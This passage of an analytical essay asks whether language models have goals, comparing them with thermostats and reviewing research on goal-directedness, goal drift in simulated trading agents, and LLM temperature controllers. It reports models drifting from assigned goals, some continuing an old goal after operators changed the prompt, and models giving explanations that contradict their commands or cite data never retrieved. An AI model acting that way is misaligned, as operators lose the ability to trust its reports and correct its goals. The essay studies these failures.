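Repeating the last reply at a sampling temperature of zero would not show whether the chatbot had committed to an object earlier, because it would name the kettle every time. A better test would be to save a copy of the game after each question and ask every copy for the object. If the copy from the third question named a spoon, but the chatbot later said in the original game that the object uses electricity, the chatbot could not have been committed to the spoon.

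Shanahan and colleagues treat the character the same way as the object. A character can appear to have goals, but the simulator that produces it has none, "not even simulated versions". They add in a footnote that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing "kettle" in a hidden monologue at the start, which would give all its later answers a fixed object to agree with. The same method could keep a goal fixed, as long as the software keeps the note in the model's input.

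The argument is convincing about the network but less so about a single conversation. A thermostat's mechanism can hold either 20°C or 26°C, but once someone sets the dial, the device holds only that temperature until someone turns the dial again. A prompt can work like a dial, although it only makes other aims less probable and does not rule them out. The character the model plays can also change gradually even if nobody changes the prompt, because the model's own output becomes part of its input.

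Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" when a chatbot can affect the world, such as by sending email. Their analysis is also about base models, and developers use posttraining partly to make one friendly, helpful character much more probable than the rest. A current chatbot should therefore be less divided among characters than the model they describe.

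The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, reaches a similar conclusion from the training data. He calls pure language models "agent smoothies" because they are trained on millions of documents by people with different outlooks. He says they lack, among other things, consistent desires or goals that they pursue over the long term. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. If the user keeps telling it that its opinion is wrong, it will often switch back and forth between two incompatible positions.

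Buckner acknowledges that this may not apply to more recent models, to which developers have added hidden prompts, longer inputs and other aids to consistency. He suspects that hidden prompts and longer inputs only work around the problem, and he has more hope for systems that combine a language model with other components, such as a memory. The mixture in the training data is a good reason to expect conflicting aims in a pure model, but it does not show how much conflict remains after posttraining.

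### What training rewards and what the trained model does

Some critics in effect give the network a single goal, to produce likely text. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". If that description were complete, a chatbot's helpfulness in one conversation and its hostility in another would both be by-products of the same goal.

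This view commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since what training rewarded need not be what the trained system does. Suppose an engineer tries thousands of room controllers and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints from occupants, which holds the room at 22°C. The engineer selected for few complaints, but the controller responds to temperature and would still hold 22°C if the occupants went away for a month. Similarly, pretraining rewarded accurate prediction of the next token, but during a conversation there is no original text to compare the output with and no reward to gain.

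The claim that a language model's goal is to produce likely text depends on what "likely" means. If it means likely according to the model's own probabilities, the claim is true of any language model, whatever it writes, and so explains nothing about its behaviour. If it means likely in ordinary human writing, the claim is often false of a chatbot. On a web page, one exam question often follows another, but a chatbot usually answers an exam question, because posttraining has changed which continuations are probable.

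A model can also develop abilities that its training did not directly reward. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Tracking the board evidently helped the network predict moves. The experiment shows that "it predicts moves" is an incomplete description of the network, but it does not show that the network had a goal such as winning. The moves it produced were mostly legal, which is a much lower standard than playing to win.

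Cappelen and Dever make the stronger claim that training can give a model aims. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer's function comes from its designer. Neither explanation fits a trained network well, so they propose a third. Training keeps the weights that score well and changes those that score badly, which in their view is similar enough to evolution to create aims. They argue that ChatGPT aims at truth in this way, because the people who wrote its training text were mostly trying to write what was true.

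The comparison with evolution is reasonable, but it gives less support than they suggest to the idea that a model aims at truth. Pretraining favours weights that help predict the text, including any popular mistakes in it. If a model's aims come from what training favoured, its aim could just as easily be to produce likely text. Posttraining fits their account better, since it rewards answers that people judge honest or helpful. They themselves trace the goal of answering users helpfully to reinforcement learning.

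### Two boxes that draw their own set points

A chatbot might pursue different goals in different conversations, or it might have no single goal even within one conversation. Two simple control boxes show why the difference matters. Each controls a heater and a cooler that change a room's temperature by 0.3°C a minute, and the temperature otherwise stays constant. Both choose between set points of 20 and 26°C by tossing a fair coin. The first tosses once, when someone switches it on, and keeps the result, while the second tosses again every minute.

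If the room starts at 23°C, the first box brings it to its selected temperature in 10 minutes and holds it there. The second box heats the room by 0.3°C after one result and cools it by 0.3°C after the other. On average, the room takes 100 minutes to reach either 20 or 26°C, and another 7 hours to get from one to the other. In the long run, it spends as much time at 23°C as at any other step between 20 and 26°C.

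| Test | One toss at the start | A toss every minute |
|---|---|---|
| First command, over many rooms | Half heat, half cool | Half heat, half cool |
| Chance that the second command matches the first | 100% | 50% |
| Someone warms the room from 20 to 22°C | Returns to 20°C in about 7 minutes, if that is the set point | No steady return |
| Someone warms the room to 28°C | Returns to the set point | Returns to 26°C in about 7 minutes, then wanders |

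An observer who recorded only the first command in many different rooms could not tell the boxes apart. The first box passes the test of persistence, although nobody could predict its set point before switching it on. A system can therefore vary between runs and still have a stable goal within each run. The second box has no stable set point, but it reliably keeps the room between 20 and 26°C, because outside that range both results of the toss lead to the same command. A system with conflicting aims can still be stable in situations where those aims require the same action.

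The second box would behave like the first if it recorded its first result and followed it from then on. A language model does something similar when it states an aim, because the statement stays in the input and makes continuations that fit it more probable. The model can still depart from the stated aim, unlike a system with a fixed set point, so experiments are needed to determine which box a given model resembles.

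### Stability from one conversation to the next

Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable output may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, its behaviour is hard to interpret as different means to one end. They offer two replies that they think deserve further work.

One reply is that each session with a chatbot creates a new agent. The agent that writes poetry today and the one that plays chess tomorrow have different goals, but each does a difficult task well, and its goal helps to explain how.

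Cappelen and Dever give an example that fits this reply. A user can show ChatGPT a chess position and ask it to choose whether to play to win or to lose, and its choice then guides its later moves. They use the example against the objection that a model's goals are not its own because training put them there. They add that parents instil many interests in their children that are still the children's own. A critic might object that the model chose only because the user asked it to. They answer that people rarely choose an interest for the sake of some further interest, so it would be unfair to demand this of a model.

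This answer is convincing if having a goal only means directing behaviour at an outcome. The chess example is weaker evidence of a stable goal, because another run from the same position might produce the opposite choice. Cappelen and Dever allow for this by distinguishing transitory goals, such as winning a game, from persistent ones, such as answering questions helpfully.

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. A chatbot that gives two people contradictory answers might be telling each of them what they want to hear, so the contradiction would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. But "pleasing the user" can fit almost any answer after the fact. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to predict beforehand which answer would please a particular user, and compare that prediction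 with one based on accuracy or on the prompt alone.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked for another kind of stability. They gave models a goal and measured how much of their ability the models used to reach it:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model would average 16.8 cm if it fully used its measuring ability. If its towers actually average 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. A thermostat would also score 1 at holding the temperature, because it leaves no ability unused.

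The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it separately on the parts of a task. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 cm. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Some tasks also included random disruptions, such as a 20% chance that the environment would replace the model's action with a different one.

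Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got a reading of 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

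Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in mostly the same order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that a model's tendency to pursue whatever goal it is given is fairly stable, even though the goal changes with the prompt. The evidence comes from one simulated world of blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses. They also measured only how models pursued goals stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring blocks early may be following another tendency from its training, such as keeping answers short.

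A low score would not show that a model has no goal. Cappelen and Dever warn against the "performance–existence fallacy", the assumption that poor performance proves a capacity is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and walk away from conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no desires. This is a fair reply to objections based on isolated mistakes, but a weaker one to objections based on instability, because on many accounts a pattern of behaviour is the main evidence for a goal, and an unstable model may lack that pattern.

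### Stability within a long task

Long tasks test whether a model keeps a goal within one run. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models ran a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, but none directly ordered it to change its goal. The drift score compared the share of available money that the agent put into suitable stocks with its share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

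All four models drifted to some degree. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The models drifted in both directions, so they were not just returning to one built-in preference. A more emphatic prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

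Drift need not continue without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how far a conversation has diverged, D, by assuming that the average change from one turn to the next is:

average change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to settle at −a/b. With a at 0.2 and b at −0.5, it settles at 0.4, and if it reaches 1.0, it tends to fall by 0.3 on the next turn. This resting value is like that of the sampling thermostat, which held steady slightly off its set point. In the experiments, reminders lowered the resting value. The correlation between D and its next change was below −0.7, which the paper takes as evidence of a restoring force.

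That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If D were drawn independently on every turn around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the correlation would already be about −0.7. For the temperature in the second box's room, it would be only about −0.08. The result counts against slow wandering like that room's, but it does not show that anything in the model corrects the divergence. To test for correction, an experimenter would have to disturb the model and see whether the divergence returns to its earlier level, as one would test a room by warming it.

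Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same trading simulation. Under the original kind of pressure, all of them kept to the goal of profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, run the fund for 30 steps, and it drifted from that goal. Each newer model took over for 10 more steps with that record in its input.

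GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally moved further from it. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Most models also varied considerably between runs. For some models, the record of earlier decisions thus competed with the prompt in setting the goal.

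Drift also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only when the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues suggest that some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. An agent that invests all its new money for profit but keeps its old low-emission stocks may have taken "maximise profits" to apply only to new purchases. The effect of wording varied between models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash even drifted slightly more with the more explicit prompt.

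In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Almost no runs mixed the two goals, so in this respect the models behaved like the box that tosses its coin once. The models that failed to switch held their old goal as steadily as a thermostat whose dial is stuck.

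## Whether it matters that the output is text

Even a model that holds a goal steadily can pursue it only by producing text. A thermostat starts a cooler by closing a circuit, but the word "on" doesn't cool anything by itself, and it refers to a cooler only because people use it that way. Either point might seem to rule out a model having goals about a room. But text may also give a model something a thermostat lacks, because a sentence can express goals that a dial can't.

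### Language models in the thermostat's place

A thermostat's switch, like a language model's text, does nothing to a room by itself. If an electrician disconnects the cooler, the switch still closes at 24.5°C, but the room stays warm. If the switch is wired to a bell in a caretaker's office instead, the room cools only when the caretaker comes and turns on the cooler. The effect of a model's output "on" also depends on what it is connected to. A chatbot's advice has an effect only if the user acts on it, as with the caretaker and the bell, while an agent's harness relays the output directly, as the wires to the cooler do.

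Researchers have tested this by using language models as thermostats. In *Large Language Models for Control*, published in November 2025, Rasheed, Ravik and San used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run a small greenhouse, a 50 by 50 by 60 cm acrylic box with a 100-watt heater, fans and a live plant. At each step, a program inserted the target temperature, the current temperature and the temperature outside the box into a written question about how to set the heater and fan. GPT-4o answered with a heater setting between zero and full power, an "on" or "off" for the fan, and a short rationale.

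One version of the controller worked from the question alone, while others could also use records of earlier runs or a predictive model. All of them followed a changing target temperature. The extra tools changed the style of control more than its accuracy. The version with records often ran the heater close to zero or full power, and some of those with a predictive model still oscillated near the target.

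*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, compares GPT-4o with two other controllers in the greenhouse. One was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation. The other used model predictive control, a standard method that calculates the likely results of different settings and picks the best. Model predictive control had the lowest average error, and the errors of the GPT-4o versions varied widely. But the temperature sensor was accurate only to within 0.5°C, so the researchers did not think they could call any controller the best.

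The comparison also shows that text differs little from other kinds of output once a machine has to carry it out. The predictive controller's output has to be translated into a command, just as GPT-4o's does. The controller calculates a fraction for the fan, such as 0.7, but the fan can only be on or off, so a program rounds the fraction to 0 or 1. The heater receives the same kind of signal from either system.

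A later study, *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, compared five models at the same task. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had each model follow a changing target for about 360 one-minute steps. They mention a "real-world system" in their introduction, but according to their description of the method, the models received temperatures from a simulated box with the same dimensions as the greenhouse.

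Qwen-3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, kept the box an average of 0.086°C from the target temperature. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B also had average errors below 1°C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cool for most of the run. None of the five is a frontier model by the standards of 2026, so the failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

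The example thermostat does worse than Qwen-3 on this measure. Its room moves steadily between 23.5 and 24.5°C, so the temperature is on average 0.25°C from the set point. But Qwen-3 had an advantage because it could choose any heater power, while the thermostat can only switch the cooler on or off. The simulation also left out the problems of a real sensor. The greenhouse's sensor could not have confirmed an error as small as 0.086°C. A short formula could set the heater as well as Qwen-3 did. The experiment is useful here because it shows a system whose only output is text doing what a thermostat does.

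### From the prompt to the heater

One step of the simulation shows what the model contributes. The prompt that Østensen and colleagues wrote states the goal, which is to bring the temperature *T* to the set point *T*ₛₚ. It also defines the error:

e = T − Tₛₚ

The prompt states that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, and recommends smaller settings when the error is small. The model has to reply in a fixed format, with an explanation followed by numbers for the heater and the fan.

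In one case, the box was at 25°C, the set point was 30°C and the outside air was at 20°C. Qwen-3 wrote that the box was 5°C too cool and that such a large error called for a high heater setting. It then set the heater to 0.80 and the fan to 0. A program extracted those two numbers from the text and passed them on. Judging by other steps of the simulation, full power warms the box by about 0.25°C a minute, so a setting of 0.80 would bring it to about 25.2°C after a minute. The next prompt would contain the new temperature, and the error would have shrunk from −5 to about −4.8°C, which is negative feedback even though part of the loop is text.

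The prompt supplies much of what a manufacturer builds into a thermostat: the set point, the formula for the error, and the direction in which each device moves the temperature. The model only has to subtract, choose between heating and cooling, and decide how much to heat or cool. The greenhouse prompt, by contrast, gave GPT-4o the three temperatures but no formula, and did not explain what a heater or a fan does, so the model had to rely on its training for that knowledge.

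Pursuit of the goal depended on the model as well as the prompt. Gemma-3 1B received the same instructions through the same harness, but only the other model gave commands that served the goal. Half an hour into Gemma's run, with the box at 23.6°C and the target at 26.8°C, it turned the heater off and the fan on, with the explanation that the fan would raise the temperature. Gemma's text did control the fan, which cooled the box when it needed heating.

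Text output can fail in some ways that a switch cannot. A model can leave out a number or write a command that the program cannot read, which is why Østensen and colleagues required a fixed format. Generating text is also slow. In a different simulation by Wang, Liu and colleagues, even a small model took an average of 3.84 seconds to produce each command. This delay would hardly matter in a room whose temperature changes by a fraction of a degree a minute, but it would make the same model too slow to balance a broomstick.

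These experiments show less about randomness. The run names in *Large Language Models for Control* include the sampling temperature, which is zero for every run the paper discusses. The companion paper lists temperature among the settings to investigate but discusses no results for it, and Østensen and colleagues do not state the temperature they used. The sampling thermostat suggests that a little randomness would make control somewhat looser without destroying it, but none of these studies reports measuring this for a language model.

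### Derived meaning

The other objection accepts that text can control a heater, but denies that this gives a model a goal about rooms. It goes back to Searle, whose paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* also rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. Searle imagined himself in a closed room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules for matching one set of symbols with another. Readers outside would find the answers sensible, but he would not understand them. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand its symbols either, and that they have meaning only for the people who write and use the program.

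A sign has derived meaning if it means something only because its makers or users give it that meaning. A red traffic light means "stop" because people agreed that it should. In Searle's view, a person's thought that the light is red is different, because it would be about the light even if nobody interpreted it. If everything in a language model has only derived meaning, a model told to keep a room at 24°C has at most a goal about words and numerals, which refer to the room and its temperature only because people read them that way.

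In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the objection more precise. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, he set understanding aside and asked how a system's symbols could mean anything without people to interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word is defined only by other Chinese words, so the learner could keep looking up words forever without finding out which one refers to horses. Harnad raised this symbol grounding problem about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but a model that learns only from text seems to have the same difficulty, even though it turns the words into lists of numbers.

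In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein retell Bender and Koller's example of an extremely intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. By listening to messages between two islanders, the octopus learns to imitate their conversation, although it has never seen anything on land. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus would not understand the message, because it has learned how words go together but has no way to connect them to things.

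### The strip and the numeral

A thermostat's response to temperature does not seem to depend on any convention for representing it, because its bimetallic strip bends as it warms. A language model receives the temperature as text, and nothing in the model gets warmer when its input contains "25" instead of "24". The choice of numeral is also arbitrary, since a developer who preferred Fahrenheit would have had the harness write "77" for the same room.

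The contrast is weaker when a sensor supplies the numeral. If the room warms from 24 to 25°C, the sensor's reading changes, the harness writes "25" and the model's probabilities shift towards cooling. Goldstein and Levinstein mention thermometers as a standard example of things that carry information about the world, and the philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of representation on this relation. The numeral in the prompt carries information about the room in the same sense. It depends on the temperature through more steps than the bend in the strip does, but it would have been different if the room had been cooler.

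A digital thermostat lies between the two. Its chip might store 25 as 11001, a code that engineers chose and could have chosen differently. Although the code determines which digits stand for each temperature, whether the digits change with the temperature depends on the sensor. The numbers on a thermostat's dial are also a convention. An occupant could repaint them in Fahrenheit, and the thermostat would hold the room at the same temperature as before.

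A temperature that a user types from memory has a weaker connection to the room, and one in a novel may have no connection to any room. The model on its own has no independent way to tell these cases apart. This is a real difference from the thermostat's strip, which a description of a hot day cannot bend. But the difference comes from what people have connected to the model's input. A thermostat whose sensor wire ran to another building would also fail to track the temperature of its own room.

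Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, tested how changing the symbols in a language model's commands affects its control of a room's temperature. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to heat and cool a simulated room by choosing among five commands. In these commands, Q stood for one unit of power, so "+Q" meant heating and "−2Q" meant cooling at double power. They then replaced Q with F. The model always used the new letter, but its command matched the one that a set of expert rules prescribed only 74.1% of the time, compared with 91.5% in the main simulations. The temperature nevertheless stayed in the target range for 95% of the steps.

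Wang and colleagues take the 95% as a sign that the model's decisions still worked when they differed from the expert's. Their published procedure makes this doubtful. It compares each command with the one the rules prescribe, prompts the model again if they differ, and applies the rules' command if the model runs out of attempts. If the researchers left this check in place, the room received the rules' command at every step, and the 95% is not evidence about the model.

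The drop in matching commands is more informative. Replacing one arbitrary letter with another doesn't change the task, but it apparently made the model's choices worse. This suggests that the choices depended partly on the familiar letter, not only on what it stood for.

### Replies to the grounding problem

Goldstein and Levinstein think the grounding argument relies on too simple a picture of how a representation connects to what it represents. A language model has never seen a cat, but cats caused people to write about cats, and that text shaped the model's weights. A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

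Goldstein and Levinstein also think that a sufficiently capable system could work out what kind of world would produce the text it receives, much as scientists work out the properties of particles they can't see. Some experiments support this. When researchers trained networks on sequences produced by a hidden process, the networks' internal states came to match what an ideal observer would conclude about it. Goldstein and Levinstein remain undecided about the octopus thought experiment. They add that even a successful argument against text-only models would not settle much, because many current models also take in images.

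Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images would not solve the problem by themselves. They distinguish five relations that people call "grounding". The one at issue here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. They think a system can have this connection without links to sight and movement, or have those links without it. To show this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

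"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that referential grounding requires a causal connection to the world and a history that gives the representation a function. The history is needed because a representation must be able to be wrong. Evolution selected certain nerve cells in the visual part of the brain because they responded to edges, so firing where there is no edge is an error. Without that history, it would not be. A thermostat's strip also has a function, because a manufacturer chose it for bending at the right temperature, although Searle could say that this function derives from the manufacturer's intentions.

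Language models are causally connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text, and there is evidence that the models retain some of the world's structure. Given some colour names paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, GPT-3 did well at producing codes for other names. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think such a correspondence is enough for referential grounding, because almost any two structures correspond in some way. They think the right kind of history is also needed, look for it in training, and consider models trained on human feedback the best candidates.

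Human feedback is a plausible source of such a history. If people reward a chatbot's advice about heaters for being correct, then facts about heaters help determine which weights survive training. Pretraining is a less plausible source because it also rewards repeating popular mistakes.

An episode from the simulated box helps show what a mistake about the world would look like. The box was at 25°C, the set point and the outside air were both at 20°C, and the models were prompted to use the fan as little as possible. GPT-4o left the heater and the fan off, explaining that the box would cool to the outside temperature. Almost any real box would, but the equation Østensen and colleagues give for theirs assumes that no heat escapes through the walls, so with the fan off the simulated box would have stayed at 25°C indefinitely.

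GPT-4o's explanation fitted the prompt and was well put, but it was wrong about the box because it relied on a generalisation that holds for ordinary boxes. The command was also wrong, and the box would have stayed 5°C too warm whether or not anyone read the output. This answers a reply that a defender of the objection could make, that the explanation was mistaken only for people who read it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* does not claim that language models understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it is not evidence of understanding. This is a fair challenge to anyone who hopes to infer a mind from grounding. It matters less for goals in the broad sense, which do not require a mind. Grounding would not prove that a model has a goal either, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is unlikely to be enough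 for agency.

The objection from derived meaning would also apply to thermostats. According to this objection, a model's goal concerns only the numeral in its prompt, because the model would stop cooling the room if the harness always wrote "24". But a thermostat whose strip jammed in the position for 24°C would also let the room keep getting hotter, so by the same reasoning its goal would concern only the shape of a piece of metal. One can accept or reject this conclusion for both systems, but the model's use of text is no reason to treat them differently.

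### Goals put into words

A prompt can name several aims and rank them, whereas a dial lets an occupant choose only one number. Østensen and colleagues used such rankings to make the task harder. In some runs, they told the models to put using the heater as little as possible first and matching the set point second. In others, the first priority was to limit use of the fan.

| Model | Hold the set point | Spare the heater first | Spare the fan first |
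|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.086°C from target | 0.098°C | 0.104°C |
| GPT-4o | Under 1°C | Under 0.2°C | Clearly worse, slow to cool |
| Mistral 7B | Under 1°C | 6.5°C | Box grew steadily warmer |
| Phi-4 Mini | Several degrees too cool | Failed | Better, by relying on the heater |
| Gemma-3 1B | Several degrees too cool | Failed, but less badly | Failed |

When the prompt told Qwen-3 to spare the heater or the fan, it used that device less and still controlled the temperature almost as well. The small models' results show that temperature alone can be misleading. Gemma came closer to the target when told to spare the heater, but only because it used the heater *more*. Phi-4 Mini did better when told to spare the fan, apparently because it stopped running the fan at the wrong times.

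Mistral almost stopped using the heater, and Østensen and colleagues attribute its error of 6.5°C to an inability to balance the two aims. But the prompt ranked minimising heater use first, and read literally, Mistral's behaviour fit that instruction better than Qwen-3's did. This reading doesn't explain why Mistral also ran the fan when the box was already too cool. At one point the box was about 3°C below the target, and Mistral's stated reason for turning on the fan was "to reduce the temperature". Leaving the fan off would have kept the box warmer without using the heater more.

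The prompt never specified how much accuracy the models should give up to save a minute of heating. Model predictive control requires an exact answer. In the greenhouse experiments, the version of that controller with a penalty for using the heater and fan tried to keep the following cost low:

cost = 10 × (target − temperature)² + fan² + heater²

Running the fan adds a penalty of 1, the same as being 0.32°C away from the target, since 10 × 0.32² is about 1. The engineer who chose the number 10 decided how to weigh a minute of fan use against temperature error. A language model given the instruction "minimal usage of the fan" has to choose that weighting itself, and two models can choose different weightings that are both consistent with the instruction.

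Words are also easy to change. To discourage the use of the fan and heater, the greenhouse researchers gave the predictive controller new weights and trained a separate reinforcement learning network over 100,000 simulated steps, while for GPT-4o they rewrote a sentence. Every version of GPT-4o then used the fan less, though the effect was small in those that had seldom used it. The versions with a predictive model cut back more but followed the target less closely when it fell, because the fan was their main way of cooling.

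This flexibility is a large practical advantage, but it is not a difference in kind, because it affects only how many goals a system can have. The formula above also combines several aims, and an engineer could add dials to a thermostat to set their weights. Text allows far more goals than any practical set of dials, including some that nobody thought of when the system was built.

### When the explanation and the command disagree

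A model that produces a command and an explanation can give a false account of what it is doing. Østensen and colleagues published examples of commands with explanations, and in several of them the explanation does not match the command.

| Model | Box and target | Explanation | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 25 and 25°C | Too warm, so the heater should cool it | Heater off, fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini | 25 and 25°C | At the target, so no action is needed | Heater off, fan on |
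| Phi-4 Mini | 25 and 20°C | Too warm, so more heating will cool it | Heater at full power, fan off |
| GPT-4o | 26.95 and 26.83°C | Reduce the heater slightly from 0.40 | Heater at 0.50, fan off |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 and 26.7°C | Use the fan and reduce the heater to zero | Heater at 0.50, fan on |

When Phi-4 Mini turned up the heater to cool the box, its explanation and its command agreed, and both were wrong. In the other four cases, the command did something the explanation did not call for. Østensen and colleagues found such mismatches mainly in the two smallest models, and reported that the two strongest always acted in line with their explanations. The GPT-4o examples in their own tables show that this slightly overstates the models' consistency.

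The greenhouse experiments produced similar discrepancies. In one run, the researchers told GPT-4o to consult the records of an earlier experiment, but the search for the temperatures never ran. GPT-4o nevertheless set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan and cited "historical data" as its reason. According to the researchers, the settings resembled those it had used shortly before. They could tell that the stated reason was false because the harness logged every search.

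In another run, GPT-4o had to warm the greenhouse from 27 to 30°C and tested four settings on a predictive model. The prediction for full power was 30.08°C, and for 80% power it was 28.93°C. GPT-4o chose 80%. The published account of the run gives the sensible reason that full power might overshoot the target. The account also includes the claim that 80% came closest to 30°C, although the prediction for full power was closer. The researchers shortened these accounts for publication, so the false statement may not be GPT-4o's own.

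These cases show only that a model's account of its behaviour can be wrong, even about a command in the same reply. They are not evidence that the models were hiding their goals. The small models seem to have been confused about heaters and fans, and a model that wanted to deceive its operators would gain little by announcing that no action was needed and then running a noisy fan. In the block-building experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro similarly wrote that it should probably measure again and then didn't.

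A plausible explanation that matches the command may not be the reason for it. Østensen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2023 paper by Turpin and others, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their own study checked whether the explanations made physical sense and agreed with the commands, but not whether the explanations helped produce the commands.

Such a test would be fairly simple because the required format puts the explanation first, so the explanation is already part of the model's input when it generates the number for the heater. A researcher could stop the model after the explanation, change "too cool" to "too warm", and let it continue. If the model then turned on the fan, the explanation would have influenced the command. If it still turned on the heater, the command would depend mainly on something else, such as the temperatures in the prompt.

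A thermostat's display can also be wrong, though in a more limited way. It may show a snowflake symbol for cooling while a broken relay keeps the cooler off, so an occupant has to check the room to know what the thermostat is doing. A language model's actions need checking in the same way. Someone who read only GPT-4o's last explanation in the table would have believed the heater was off, when it was running at half power against the fan.

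## Prediction, learning and having something at stake

A thermostat also lacks abilities unrelated to the form of its output. *The Road to Wanting* lists three: predicting the consequences of an action, searching possible actions for one that leads to a preferred result, and learning from what happens. These abilities are a more plausible basis for a difference in kind, because a system that cannot foresee any outcome might seem unable to aim at one.

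### The stuck thermometer

In the essay's example, a thermostat turns on the heater below 70°F, but its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, so the heater runs forever. A person would be surprised that the reading never rose, but the thermostat doesn't predict a rise, so the lack of change doesn't affect what it does.

A language model's response to the same readings would depend first on its harness. If the harness sends only the current temperature, the model gets the same input every time and has no more reason to stop than the thermostat. If the harness keeps earlier readings and commands in the input, the model can detect that two hours of heating have not changed the reading, but it still has to work out why. The thermometer may be stuck, or heat may be escaping through an open window as fast as the heater supplies it. In cold weather, the model could find out by turning the heater off for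 half an hour. The reading would fall if a window were open but stay at 67°F if the thermometer were stuck.

Detecting a stuck sensor would use all three of the missing abilities, since the model would have to predict different results for a working sensor and a stuck one, choose an action that tells them apart, and change its commands afterwards. An experimenter could test this by giving a model true readings in some runs and stuck ones in others, without mentioning that sensors can fail. The model's commands would matter more than its comments, because models do not always do what they write.

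Passing the test would not prove much by itself. An engineer could give a thermostat a rule to sound an alarm if the heater runs for two hours without changing the reading. That thermostat would detect the stuck thermometer but not one that always reads five degrees too low.

*The Road to Wanting* describes a similar uncertainty about digger wasps. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. She may have learned from experience, or her rules may have been slightly less rigid.

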